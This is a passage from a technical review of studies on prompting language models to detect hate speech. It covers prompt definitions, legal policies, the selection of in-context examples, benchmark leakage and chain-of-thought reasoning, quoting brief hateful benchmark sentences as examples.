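The fall from 34.8% to 23.3% can't be attributed to the exceptions clause alone, because the prompts in the last three columns also contained the base definition and the list of characteristics, so they differ from the first column in several ways. Comparing the two middle columns is fairer because those prompts differ only in the clause. With the exceptions clause, the error rate was 5 points lower than with the implicit-hate clause on the misleading harmless sentences, but 9 points higher on disguised spellings and 11 points higher on indirect hate.

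The researchers conclude that a clause reduces errors on the type of sentence it describes. That fits the implicit-hate clause's effect on indirect hate. But the exceptions clause contains nothing about spelling, and "I h4te immigrants" is not really an attack on someone's personality or opinions. A simpler explanation is that the exceptions clause makes the model less likely to flag sentences of any kind, and the implicit-hate clause makes it more likely to.

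Llama-3's results look similar. It wrongly flagged 67% of the misleading harmless sentences with the implicit-hate clause and 54% with the exceptions clause, but it missed slightly less hate with the implicit-hate clause. Neither clause changed Flan-T5's results much.

This would also explain why the same text can help one model and hurt another. Naming implicit hate and likely harms helped Mistral, which was missing hate, but lowered Llama-3's score on HateCheck from 79.7 to 76.0 because Llama-3 was already flagging too much. It makes sense to check whether a model misses hate or flags too much on a few hundred labelled posts before choosing the clause.

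Willingness to flag isn't the only factor, though. In *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Dragomir (2026) tested Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) on HateCheck with seven definitions. One was a basic sentence about abusive language aimed at protected groups. Another, the "restrictive" definition, required explicit endorsement of harm, exclusion or negative judgement, and excluded references to hate speech and criticism of it.

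With the restrictive definition instead of the basic one, Llama-3's accuracy rose from 3% to 22% on harmless sentences that quote hate to condemn it, and from 56% to 69% on sentences that negate a hateful statement. But it fell from 45% to 35% on insults aimed at individuals, which are also harmless by HateCheck's standard. The wording therefore seems to affect, at least a little, which kinds of sentence the model flags, because a definition that only made it less likely to flag should have raised accuracy on all three.

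The model did not always apply an exception named in the definition. The Meta-inspired definition included an exception for people who repeat hateful language to condemn or report it, but Llama-3 recognised only 16% of the condemning quotations as harmless. With a definition based on Reddit's policy, which emphasises context and attacks on vulnerable groups, it recognised 34%, the best result of the seven definitions.

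Llama-3 misclassified 355 of the 3,728 sentences whichever of the seven definitions the prompt used, and Qwen2.5 misclassified 228. More than half of those 228 sentences quoted or mentioned hate in order to object to it, such as "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting." Qwen2.5 classified 74% of the sentences correctly with every definition, so the choice of definition changed whether it was right on about a fifth of them.

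### Had Llama-3 seen the test before?

Llama-3 scored 84.8 on HateCheck with no definition, and every definition that Melis and colleagues tried lowered its score by at least 4 points. They suggest that HateCheck may have leaked into its training data, since the sentences and their labels are public and Meta has not disclosed exactly what data it used. A model that had memorised the answers would need no definition, and extra text in the prompt might make it less likely to recall them. Of the three models, only Flan-T5 improved with a definition on every test set, and it is also the only one they are sure was not trained on those sets.

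It's reasonable to suspect a leak of HateCheck, but other results count against it as the main explanation. Llama-3 and Mistral each did best without a definition on Measuring Hate Speech, which a leak of HateCheck alone would not explain. Even without a definition, Llama-3 also wrongly flagged 48% of the misleading harmless sentences, far too many for a model trained on the answers. Definitions made this over-flagging worse, which accounts for the drop without any leak.

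Contamination is still a problem when interpreting HateCheck scores, especially for recent models, whose developers have had years to include the test sentences in training data by accident. The 0.98 that Paschalides and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Sol may partly reflect memorization. One way to reduce the problem is to use a definition that changes the correct labels. For example, if the definition excludes women from the protected groups, "I hate women" does not count as hate speech under it, and a model that repeated the original label would be wrong.

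### Can a model apply a law or a platform's policy?

*The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations* (Bunovska, 2026), another Delft bachelor's thesis, changed the correct labels in this way. It used an extended HateCheck of 3,634 sentences, which adds attacks on men and white people and tags each sentence by target group and kind of attack. Three annotators decided which tags each definition covers, and fixed rules then turned the tags into a new set of labels for each definition. Researchers can use these labels to check whether a model follows the definition it was given.

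Two of the six definitions were criminal laws. Bulgaria's covers race, nationality, ethnic origin and religion, while Croatia's adds gender, sexual orientation, disability and "any other characteristics". Another two were the policies of Meta and Reddit, and Reddit's protects only marginalised or vulnerable groups. The last two came from the Hate Speech Criteria, a framework that builds a definition from five components, including the target group and what the speech incites. One stated only what counts as hate speech, and the other also stated what doesn't.

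Bunovska tested Flan-T5-XL and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with sampling turned off. All six definitions reduced Flan-T5's false alarm rate, by between 9 and 15 percentage points. Five of them also reduced Qwen2.5's, by up to 10 points, but Meta's raised it by 4. F1 on the hateful class never rose by more than 5 points. When a definition changed Flan-T5's answer, it usually corrected an error. With Bulgaria's law, 91% of the changed answers went from wrong to right.

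These figures sound encouraging, but they don't show whether the models could tell one definition from another. The published precision, recall and false alarm rates are enough to work out how many sentences each model flagged. The figures in this table are calculated from them and are not in the thesis:

| Definition in the prompt | Hateful under that definition | Flagged by Flan-T5 | Flagged by Qwen2.5 |
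|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 75% | 87% |
| Bulgarian law | 28% | 65% | 83% |
| Croatian law | 63% | 67% | 82% |
| Meta's policy | 63% | 69% | 88% |
| Reddit's policy | 50% | 67% | 84% |
| Criteria, inclusions only | 39% | 69% | 86% |
| Criteria, with exclusions | 39% | 67% | 87% |

More than twice as many sentences are hateful under the Croatian law as under the Bulgarian one, yet Flan-T5 flagged almost the same number with either definition in the prompt. Qwen2.5 flagged slightly more with the Bulgarian definition. Adding a definition made both models flag slightly fewer sentences, but mostly didn't change what they classified as hate speech. Because they flagged far too many sentences without a definition, almost any change that made them flag fewer would have improved their scores.

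Flan-T5 did make some of the right distinctions. It was especially likely to correct its answer on sentences about gender when the definition left gender out. However, in a small sample of its answers, it also stopped flagging attacks on men, such as "Men are a pest", under Meta's policy, which protects people on the basis of sex. It may have been less confident in flagging attacks on men, and so more likely to stop flagging them regardless of what the definition covered.

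Bunovska concludes that laws and platform policies generally guide models better than the structured criteria. This holds for Qwen2.5, except with Meta's policy. The evidence is weaker for Flan-T5, whose F1 rose by 3 to 4 points with the structured criteria but by only 1 to 2 with the Croatian law and Meta's policy. Such comparisons are also hard to interpret because each definition has its own labels, and a model that over-flags has more room to improve under a narrow definition.

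The labels only approximate the law. The rules count a group insult as covered by the Croatian law, which punishes incitement to violence or hatred, but a court might well disagree. Still, the texts of the two laws clearly protect different groups, and the models largely missed that difference.

With fixed labels, the Croatian law had opposite effects on Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. Of the definitions Dragomir tested, it gave Llama-3 the most false alarms (544) and the fewest misses (53), but it gave Qwen2.5 the fewest false alarms (249) and by far the most misses (469). Llama-3 seems to have treated the law as a broad prohibition and Qwen2.5 as a strict test. Dragomir counts the 469 misses as errors because the labels followed HateCheck's definition, but some of those sentences may be insults that fall short of incitement, in which case Qwen2.5 applied the law to them correctly.

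Most of this variation did not show up in accuracy. Llama-3's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86% with all seven definitions, while its false alarm rate ranged from 32% to 47%. Dragomir did not test a prompt without a definition, so these results show that the choice of definition matters but not whether including one helps.

Research with lawyers has been similarly discouraging. Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) argued in *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* that classifiers should work from enforceable legal definitions, and had legal experts label posts under eleven of them. Clear violations were hard to find, so the experts had to write additional examples. Illegal speech is therefore even rarer than hate speech in general, and false alarms will lower a classifier's precision even more.

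*Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) tested whether models could identify prosecutable hate speech when given the relevant law. They often failed to use the legal details and relied instead on what they had learned in pre-training. Smaller models trained for the task could do better than the two large language models. Bunovska cites this work as evidence that legal definitions improve classification, but the paper's own conclusion is much less favourable.

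A statutory definition is hard to apply partly because it combines several decisions in one sentence. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2022) found that people without legal training could label posts consistently once the researchers broke the legal test into simpler decisions. Classifiers also did better when they learned to identify the target group and the prohibited conduct separately. With a definition-based prompt, the model has to separate these decisions itself.

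All the models in the two Delft theses were small, and the newest dates from 2024. Larger models are generally better at following long instructions, so these results probably understate how well current models can apply a policy. Some developers also train moderation models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, specifically to apply a policy supplied in the prompt. Giving such a model the Bulgarian and Croatian laws in turn would be a good test, since a model that followed them should flag less than half as many sentences under the Bulgarian law as under the Croatian one.

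### Letting a program write the definition

Researchers can have a program search for a definition that works instead of choosing one themselves. In *ELPO*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this for several tasks, including hate speech classification on ETHOS, a set of 998 English online comments. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the prompts, and ByteDance's Doubao-pro labelled the comments.

The search started from a general prompt that asked whether the text was hate speech, Yes or No. In each round, the program collected comments that Doubao-pro had mislabelled and asked GPT-4o to work out why and revise the prompt. It also asked GPT-4o to reword and combine earlier prompts, and to write a prompt aimed at the comments mislabelled most often. Each round produced 16 new prompts.

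Testing every prompt on every comment would be expensive, so the program tested only the promising ones. One of its two methods sorts similar prompts into groups and gives each group a priority of

average score + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where N is the number of tests so far, n is the number spent on that group, and c is a constant. A group gets a high priority if its prompts have scored well or if the program has hardly tried them. At the end, several good but different prompts label each comment, and a weighted vote decides the answer.

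The prompt grew from a bare question to several hundred words. One of the final prompts defines hate speech as hostility towards a protected group, then gives seven numbered rules. They cover sarcasm and coded language, explain when an insult to one person counts, exclude general criticism and frustration, and instruct the model to answer No when the evidence is ambiguous. GPT-4o was not given the taxonomy, but it produced several of the elements that Melis and colleagues found in human definitions, including the list of characteristics, the implicit-hate clause and the exceptions.

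F1 rose from 93.0 with the bare question to 98.4 with a definition added. This amounts to about a dozen more correct answers, because the test had only 217 comments. The margin of error is roughly 4 points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

The rules don't explain the whole result, either. The final prompts also contained labelled examples, and the vote raised the score, since versions of the system without it scored between 95.1 and 97.7. According to the description of the voting method, the program also set the vote's weights using the test data. This would normally be a serious flaw, but it hardly matters here because a vote with equal weights scored 98.3.

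The search mainly fitted the prompts to the habits of the ETHOS annotators. Doubao-pro repeatedly misclassified the comment "all mental illnesses are awful and must be treated", which the dataset labels as hate speech. Most readers would probably call it clumsy sympathy. But the program treated the label as correct, so the final prompts stress that mental and physical health are protected characteristics, and one adds that people often overlook them. Those instructions may slightly improve the score on ETHOS but cause false positives on a platform where people talk about their illnesses.

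## Do labelled examples in the prompt help, and which ones?

Labelled examples show the model how a definition applies to particular posts, but their record so far is mixed. In tests by Guo and colleagues, ten random examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, while in Im's tests, 24 hand-picked examples greatly improved Qwen2-7B's score. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than whether the prompt has any.

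Researchers call the effect of examples in-context learning, although nothing in the model changes. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, but examples in a prompt leave the weights as they were. They are part of the text that the model continues, so they change the probabilities of what comes next. The effect ends with the reply, and the program has to send the examples again with every post. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, write the chosen label as

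label = argmax over y of P(y | t, D, x)

where t is the instruction, D is the set of labelled examples, x is the post, and y is one of the permitted labels. The program takes whichever label the model considers most probable given all three.

Examples can show the model which labels are allowed, what format the answer should have, and what the annotators counted as hate speech. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, saw the effect on format when they gave Google's Gemma-4 26B True-or-False questions about 3,263 German tweets. Without examples, the model returned a request for more information instead of an answer on 648 of the tweets, but it almost always answered when the prompt included examples.

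It is less clear that examples show a model where to draw the line between hate speech and other text. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing correct labels with random ones hardly lowered scores across a range of tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. The experiments used older models, and hate speech may be different because the annotators' standard is harder to guess. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that a handful of examples will teach a model a new policy.

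### Three ways to choose examples

Random selection is the simplest way to choose examples. The program draws, say, four hateful and four harmless posts from a labelled pool and uses the same eight in every prompt. However, the eight may all be alike, or may leave out the kind of post that the model gets wrong.

The other two methods need a measure of how similar two posts are. A small model called a sentence embedding model turns each post into a list of numbers, usually several hundred, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two such lists, a and b, when treated as arrows:

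cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products, and |a| is the length of arrow a. The formula gives 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To choose varied examples, a program sorts the hateful posts into clusters, one for each example needed, and takes the post closest to the centre of each. It does the same with the harmless posts. Every prompt again contains the same examples, but they are probably more varied than randomly chosen ones.

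Nearest-neighbour selection gives each post its own examples. The program embeds the new post, calculates its similarity to every post in the pool, and puts the most similar hateful and harmless ones in the prompt. Suppose the new post is the earlier joke, "A family of immigrants has moved in next door, so lock up your bikes", and its embedding is (4, 3). Two numbers are far too few for a real embedding, but they keep the arithmetic short. The pool contains four invented posts:

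| Post in the pool | Label | Embedding | Similarity to the new post |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Foreign students have moved in upstairs, so hide your wallets" | Hateful | (3, 4) | 0.96 |
| "Nobody should rent a flat to people of that religion" | Hateful | (4, −3) | 0.28 |
| "An immigrant family has moved in next door and brought us a cake" | Not hateful | (5, 0) | 0.80 |
| "Someone is stealing bikes on our street, so lock yours up" | Not hateful | (0, 5) | 0.60 |

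The similarity in the top row is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. With one example per label, the program would choose the posts about the wallets and the cake. Together they show that mentioning immigrant neighbours is harmless but insinuating that they steal is not, which is the distinction the model needs. A random draw could just as easily have picked the posts about the flat and the stolen bikes, which don't show how to label an insinuation.

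### Thirty-six runs on HateCheck

Bateni (2026), in *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, another Delft bachelor's thesis, compared all three methods with a prompt that had no examples. The models were Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, in versions with between 2 and 3 billion parameters. Each prompt had either no definition, HateCheck's own definition, or a structured one based on the Hate Speech Criteria. The few-shot prompts contained four hateful and four harmless sentences in alternating order. That makes 36 combinations, and Bateni ran each once on the whole of HateCheck. These are the macro F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

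| Model | Definition | No examples | Random | Varied | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | None | 75.0 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 87.7 |
| Gemma-2 | HateCheck's own | 82.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| Gemma-2 | Structured | 82.0 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | None | 83.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | HateCheck's own | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | Structured | 80.9 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 90.7 |
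| Llama-3.2 | None | 80.2 | 84.0 | 83.9 | 94.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | HateCheck's own | 80.0 | 82.9 | 82.0 | 93.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | Structured | 79.2 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 93.8 |
| Mean | | 80.7 | 81.4 | 81.9 | 90.0 |

Random and varied examples raised the mean by only about a point, while nearest neighbours raised it by more than nine and scored highest in every row.

Random examples raised the average score slightly, but their effect differed between models. They raised Llama-3.2's score by 3 or 4 points with every definition setting, but lowered Gemma-2's by 4 or more when the prompt also had a definition. Bateni suggests that the smallest model handles long prompts worst. The eight random examples were drawn only once, so a different eight might have given better or worse results.

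Averaged over the 36 runs, the models wrongly flagged 32% of the harmless sentences and missed only 4% of the hateful ones. They did worst on insults to individuals, abuse of groups such as professions, and quotations that condemn hate. The random draw included none of these among its four harmless examples. Two of the four were compliments, such as "Gay people are fantastic", which a model would probably have classified correctly anyway.

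Clustering only partly solved this problem. When Bateni sorted each class into eight clusters, most clusters corresponded to a target group, such as Muslims or disabled people, rather than a type of statement. Picking one sentence per cluster therefore mostly varies who the sentences are about. The four harmless examples in the varied set included one quotation that condemns hate, but also two almost identical compliments.

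Definitions and examples seem to substitute for each other. Without examples, HateCheck's definition raised Gemma-2's score from 75.0 to 82.5, and the structured definition raised it to 82.0. Once the prompt contained examples, adding a definition improved the score in only one of 18 comparisons, by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. For Gemma-2, nearest-neighbour examples added 12.7 points without a definition but less than 2 with one.

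Gemma-2 may have needed guidance on what counts as hate speech, which either a definition or a few examples could provide. But the prompts with a definition also instructed the model to disregard other hate speech policies and its default moderation rules, and the prompts without one did not. Some of Gemma-2's 7.5-point gain may have come from that instruction instead of the definition.

### Near-copies in the pool

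Leakage occurs when a test gives a model information about the answers that it wouldn't have in real use. The clearest case is a prompt that contains the test post itself with its label. Bateni prevented this by removing each sentence from the pool of examples while the model classified it. But the pool still contained the rest of the test set, and most HateCheck sentences come from templates that Röttger and colleagues filled in with the names of different groups. The model could therefore be shown a labelled sentence that differed from the test sentence only in the group it named.

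The nearest neighbour can therefore be almost the same sentence. In Bateni's example, the closest hateful sentence to "I hate women" is "I despise women", and the closest harmless one is "Let me be clear: I don't hate women". The model only has to match the new sentence to the more similar of the two, which requires no concept of hate speech. A moderator's pool would rarely contain such a close match for a new post.

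The errors fit this explanation. In the best run, which used Llama-3.2 with nearest-neighbour examples and no definition, the model wrongly flagged only 8% of the harmless sentences. HateCheck's harmless sentences are hard to classify because they resemble hate speech, and a labelled near-copy in the prompt removes that difficulty. Bateni acknowledges the problem and warns that the result may not carry over to other data.

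The scores don't show how much of the gain comes from near-copies. One way to find out would be to leave out of the prompt any example that belongs to the same functional test as the sentence being classified. Another would be to score a program that uses no language model and just copies the label of the most similar labelled sentence. If it also scored around 90, the language model would be adding very little.

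### Does retrieval work on real posts?

Other studies have drawn their examples from a separate pool, which is a much fairer test. Three of them compared random examples with retrieved ones, which a program picks for their similarity to the post. The table shows their results alongside Bateni's. Bateni's row and the German row average over all models and definition settings, and the row for the twelve English datasets averages over five models.

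| Test | Examples in the prompt | No examples | Random | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, same pool (Bateni) | 8 | 80.7 | 81.4 | 90.0 |
| Implicit hate on Twitter (Kim and Lee) | 8 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 72.3 or 73.8 |
| Criminal insults in German tweets (Gnadt and colleagues) | 8 | 49.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Bias and hate in twelve English datasets (Majumdar and colleagues) | 5 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 85.1 |

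The scores are macro F1, except in the last row, which gives F1 on the biased class. Retrieval still outperforms random selection, but by 1 to 5 points instead of nearly 9.

Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the Implicit Hate Corpus, using examples from the corpus's training set. Eight random examples raised the score by 1 point. Choosing examples by embedding similarity brought the score to 72.3, and choosing them with BM25, an older method that ranks posts by shared words, brought it to 73.8. With BM25, the model wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless tweets, down from 34% without examples, and caught almost as much hate.

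Kim and Lee then built a more elaborate method that prefers examples about the same target group. It switches to BM25's choices if those examples are too dissimilar and the model also seems to be reacting to a few isolated words. This method scored 76.8, but removing either condition for switching lowered the score to about 73.8, no better than plain BM25. Because the gain depends on this specific combination, it needs to be repeated on other data.

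The German results are the least favourable to retrieval. Gnadt and colleagues entered another task in the 2026 GermEval competition, which asked whether a tweet was a criminal insult or defamation. This isn't hate speech as such, because the law also protects individuals. They tested four open models with four levels of legal detail in the prompt. Examples helped every model, but randomly chosen ones gave most of the gain. Selecting examples by embedding similarity was 5 points better than random selection for the weakest model, EuroLLM 22B. For the other three, it ranged from 1.3 points better to 1.6 points worse.

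They also ran a program that gave each tweet the label of the training tweet with the most similar wording, the kind of copying that would be useful on HateCheck. It scored 64.4, higher than any of the EuroLLM or Qwen3.5 9B runs in the main comparison, so even real tweets can repeat one another enough for copying to work fairly well. But the program missed 64% of the criminal tweets, far more than most of the language models did.

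A fixed set of examples did better than retrieval. Gnadt and colleagues drew 30 random sets of eight examples, tried each on 300 labelled tweets, and kept the best. With that set, Gemma-4 26B scored 75.4, against 73.3 with the best retrieval method. The 300 tweets came from the same labelled collection as the final test, which may have slightly inflated the chosen set's score. Still, the method takes little extra work for anyone who has already labelled a few hundred posts to test a prompt, provided they set some of those posts aside for a final check.

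*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) seems to offer the strongest evidence for retrieval. It combines twelve English datasets of stereotypes, hate speech and gendered assumptions about jobs. To guard against leakage, it excludes 3,657 test texts whose cosine similarity to a text in the example pool exceeded 0.9. All five models, of 8 to 72 billion parameters, scored 3 to 8 points higher with retrieved examples than with random ones.

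Some leakage probably remained. Three of the twelve datasets contained no harmless texts, so a text that resembled others in one of those datasets would mostly have neighbours labelled "biased", which was always the correct label. The random examples were balanced between biased and harmless texts, so they could not reveal the label in this way. Several of the other datasets are also made from templates, and a threshold of 0.9 won't detect every near-copy.

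Retrieval helped most when the models had to name the characteristic under attack. GLM-4, a 9-billion-parameter model, named exactly the right set of characteristics for 46% of the texts with five random examples and 77% with five retrieved ones. Many of these labels follow conventions that are hard to guess. For instance, Majumdar and colleagues count hostility to Arabs as racial but hostility to Jews as both racial and religious. A similar labelled text shows the model which convention applies, so the improvement is fairly good evidence that examples can convey a labelling standard as well as a format.

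The results of Zhang, Zhang and Mi suggest why retrieval helps more in some tests than in others. They tested three open 2024 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and chose examples from separate training data. On toxic English comments, each model's best F1 was almost the same with random examples as with the most similar ones, balanced by label. On spam text messages, retrieval improved all three models' best scores by 2 to 6 points. Spammers reuse their wording, so a spam message is more likely than an insult to have a near-copy in the training data. This supports the view that near-copies also explain the HateCheck result.

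### How many examples, and in what order?

More examples usually help at first, but the gain soon levels off. In *AfriHate* (2025), which covers African languages, five examples raised the scores of the larger open models by about 20 points, and going up to 20 examples added only about 3 more. Gnadt and colleagues found that Gemma-4 26B stopped improving after eight examples, while their three weaker models were still gaining at 32.

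Adding more examples sometimes lowers performance. Hossan and Roy Dipta (2025), in *PromptGuard at BLP-2025 Task 1*, sorted Bengali posts into six categories with Qwen3-32B and got their best result with three examples per category, the fewest they tried. They attribute this to models' tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. The explanation is plausible, but they compared the settings on only 174 posts. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of examples from five to ten slightly lowered all five models' scores when the examples were random and made almost no difference when they were retrieved.

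*Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's F1 on a related task, detecting extremely partisan news, fell from 0.75 with one random example to 0.59 with ten. A strong model may not need examples. *Digital Guardians* found no significant difference between zero, one and four examples when GPT-4o classified German newspaper comments using a set of rules in the prompt.

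There is probably no ideal number of examples. Schoch and Ji (2025) varied the number, choice and order of examples together on general language tasks in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*. The best number for one set of examples was often not the best for another, and whether a single example helped depended heavily on which example it was.

The mix of labels has a more predictable effect. Gnadt and colleagues compared balanced examples, four criminal and four not, with examples in the same proportion as the data, which means about one criminal tweet in eight. With fewer criminal examples, all four models flagged less:

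| Model | Precision, balanced | Precision, proportional | Recall, balanced | Recall, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| EuroLLM 22B | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

Macro F1 rose for every model, by 21 points for EuroLLM and by 1 point each for Gemma-4 26B and Qwen3.5. But Qwen3.5 then missed about two thirds of the criminal tweets, so a team that passes flagged posts to human reviewers might prefer the balanced examples despite their lower score. The mix of labels in the examples affects how readily a model flags posts, much as the clauses in a definition do. Letting the retriever determine the mix is risky because the nearest posts may all have the same label. Zhang, Zhang and Mi found that Llama did poorly on toxic comments when they let this happen.

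The order of the examples matters less, and has a similar effect. Putting the criminal examples last made three of the four German-tweet models catch more criminal tweets, but also raised more false alarms. Putting them first gave all four models a higher macro F1. That advantage did not hold on the competition's own 577 test tweets, where Gemma-4 26B scored 0.70 with proportional examples and the criminal ones first, and 0.72 with balanced examples in random order. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no reason to spend time adjusting the order.

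Examples may help more when they come from the same platform and are in the same language as the posts being classified. When Zhang, Zhang and Mi moved from standard datasets to posts from the social network Mastodon, Llama's F1 for harmful content fell from 0.89 to 0.80. It recovered to 0.88 after they replaced the examples with Mastodon posts and added a reason to each label, though it is unclear how much each change contributed. In *ProBel* (2026), a study of Arabic and English propaganda, retrieved examples in the same language as the post raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.50, while those in the other language did no better than random ones.

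## Does asking the model to think step by step help?

Asking the model to reason in writing has produced both the best and the worst results so far. Guo, Hu and colleagues tested a chain-of-thought prompt that scored 0.87 on English posts and 0.34 on Chinese comments. Their prompt let the model decide what to consider, but a prompt can also specify the steps.

A chain-of-thought prompt gets this reasoning with either a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" or examples that include written reasons. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, need neither, because their developers trained them to reason before they answer. They may write thousands of tokens of reasoning for one post.

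Without reasoning, the model picks the label y with the highest probability given the post x, or P(y | x). With any step-by-step prompt, it first writes some text z and then picks the label from P(y | x, z), so the only new input is its own text.

The reasoning can help by stating an implied meaning, such as the insinuation in the joke about the bikes, which makes the label "Yes" more likely. But the model could just as fluently write that the joke gives neighbours practical advice and insults nobody, which makes "No" more likely. The rest of the reasoning tends to follow from the first sentence. The model could also misread a harmless complaint about a landlord as an attack on landlords as a group.

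### Can a model find the unstated premise?

The best evidence that reasoning could help comes from *SoftHateBench* (2026), which used a language model to rewrite 4,745 hateful posts as arguments without slurs or threats. Each argument leaves the reader to infer the hostile conclusion. The hardest versions also contain disclaimers and never name the group. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, flagged 93.5% of the original posts but only 23.0% of the hardest versions. When the prompt also stated the missing premise, the model flagged 92.4% of the hardest versions.

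The paper concludes that the models can recognise hate but miss the reasoning step that leads to it. This is probably partly right, but the experiment exaggerates it because the program that wrote the premises started from the hostile conclusion. Three annotators checked 500 of the hardest posts and found that a reader could infer a hostile view from only 64% of them. With the premise, Qwen3-4B flagged far more than 64%, so the premise must have added some hostility that wasn't in the posts.

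It is also unclear whether a model can find the premise by itself. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, flagged only 10.7% of the hardest posts, while Google's much smaller Gemma 3 4B flagged 42.0%. But GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI also trained to reason, flagged the most, at 49.8%. These models differ in many ways besides reasoning. The main test also contained no harmless posts, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

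Reasoning could even make a model miss an implied meaning. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes reasoning models read "some" and "or" literally. "Some immigrants work" usually implies that others don't, and a model that reads it literally would miss the insult. Whether this happens with hateful posts is an open question.

### Irony and sarcasm as a substitute test

The broadest recent comparison of reasoning strategies did not include hate speech. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested nine models on news topics, types of question, film reviews, irony and sarcasm. The last two are the closest to implicit hate, because the words and the meaning differ. These are the macro F1 scores for irony, multiplied by 100:

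| Model | Label only | Step by step | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7 | 65.9 | |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.4 | 60.1 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 62.0 | |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.0 | 66.1 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.3 | 74.8 | 77.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 79.0 | 77.1 | 75.5 |

The researchers ran each combination five times, but on the same 784 tweets, so the margin of error for a difference is still about 4 points. By that standard, "Let's think step by step" had no clear effect on GPT-5.2, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Max. Longer reasoning clearly helped Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but not the other three large models.

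Guo, Zhang and Qin describe the typical gain on large models as 1% to 3%. Even that seems high for a single chain of reasoning. In their results for the five large models and five tasks, scores rose in 15 comparisons and fell in 10, with an average gain of half a point. Sampling several chains and taking a majority vote raised the average gain to one point.

The small models changed much more, in both directions. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B gained about 20 points on irony and on sarcasm. When they gave only a label, they classified 29% and 32% of the sarcasm test's tweets correctly. Most of those tweets are not sarcastic, so the two models had probably labelled nearly everything as sarcasm, and reasoning removed many of the false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B did not have this problem, and its accuracy on sarcasm fell from 78% to 56% with reasoning. On question types, all four small models lost 1 to 11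 points.

More elaborate strategies were riskier. In tree-of-thoughts prompting, the model explores several partial lines of reasoning and continues the most promising one. This strategy raised Qwen3 8B's irony score to 78.7 but cut GPT-4o mini's score on news topics from 82.8 to 48.0.

Reasoning also uses more tokens. Judging by the efficiency figures, a single reasoning chain used roughly 2 to 20 times as many as a bare label on the news task, and voting and trees often used 10 to 100 times as many. A platform would struggle to justify that for every post to gain a point or two of F1, but might justify it for the few posts that are hard for a cheaper classifier.

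### What if only 1% of harmless posts may be flagged?

A classifier usually has a score behind each answer, such as the probability of "Yes". By default it flags a post when the score is above 0.5. A platform can set a higher threshold to reduce false alarms, though it will then miss more hate. Each threshold gives a particular combination of recall and false alarm rate, called an operating point. Accuracy and F1 normally describe only the default operating point.

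Suppose a platform tests a model on 100 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts, and will accept at most 10 false alarms. It sets a strict threshold for each version of the model that just meets this limit. The numbers are invented:

| Score | Hateful posts, no reasoning | Harmless posts, no reasoning | Hateful posts, with reasoning | Harmless posts, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the strict threshold | 40 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
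| Between 0.5 and the strict threshold | 30 | 190 | 64 | 140 |
| Below 0.5 | 30 | 800 | 22 | 850 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, reasoning increases the number of hateful posts the model catches from 70 to 78, reduces false alarms from 200 to 150, and raises accuracy from 79% to 84%. But many of those 150 harmless posts have scores close to 1. The platform might need a threshold of 0.999 to exclude them, and the model then catches only 14 hateful posts. Without reasoning, a threshold of 0.9 might be enough, and the model catches 40.

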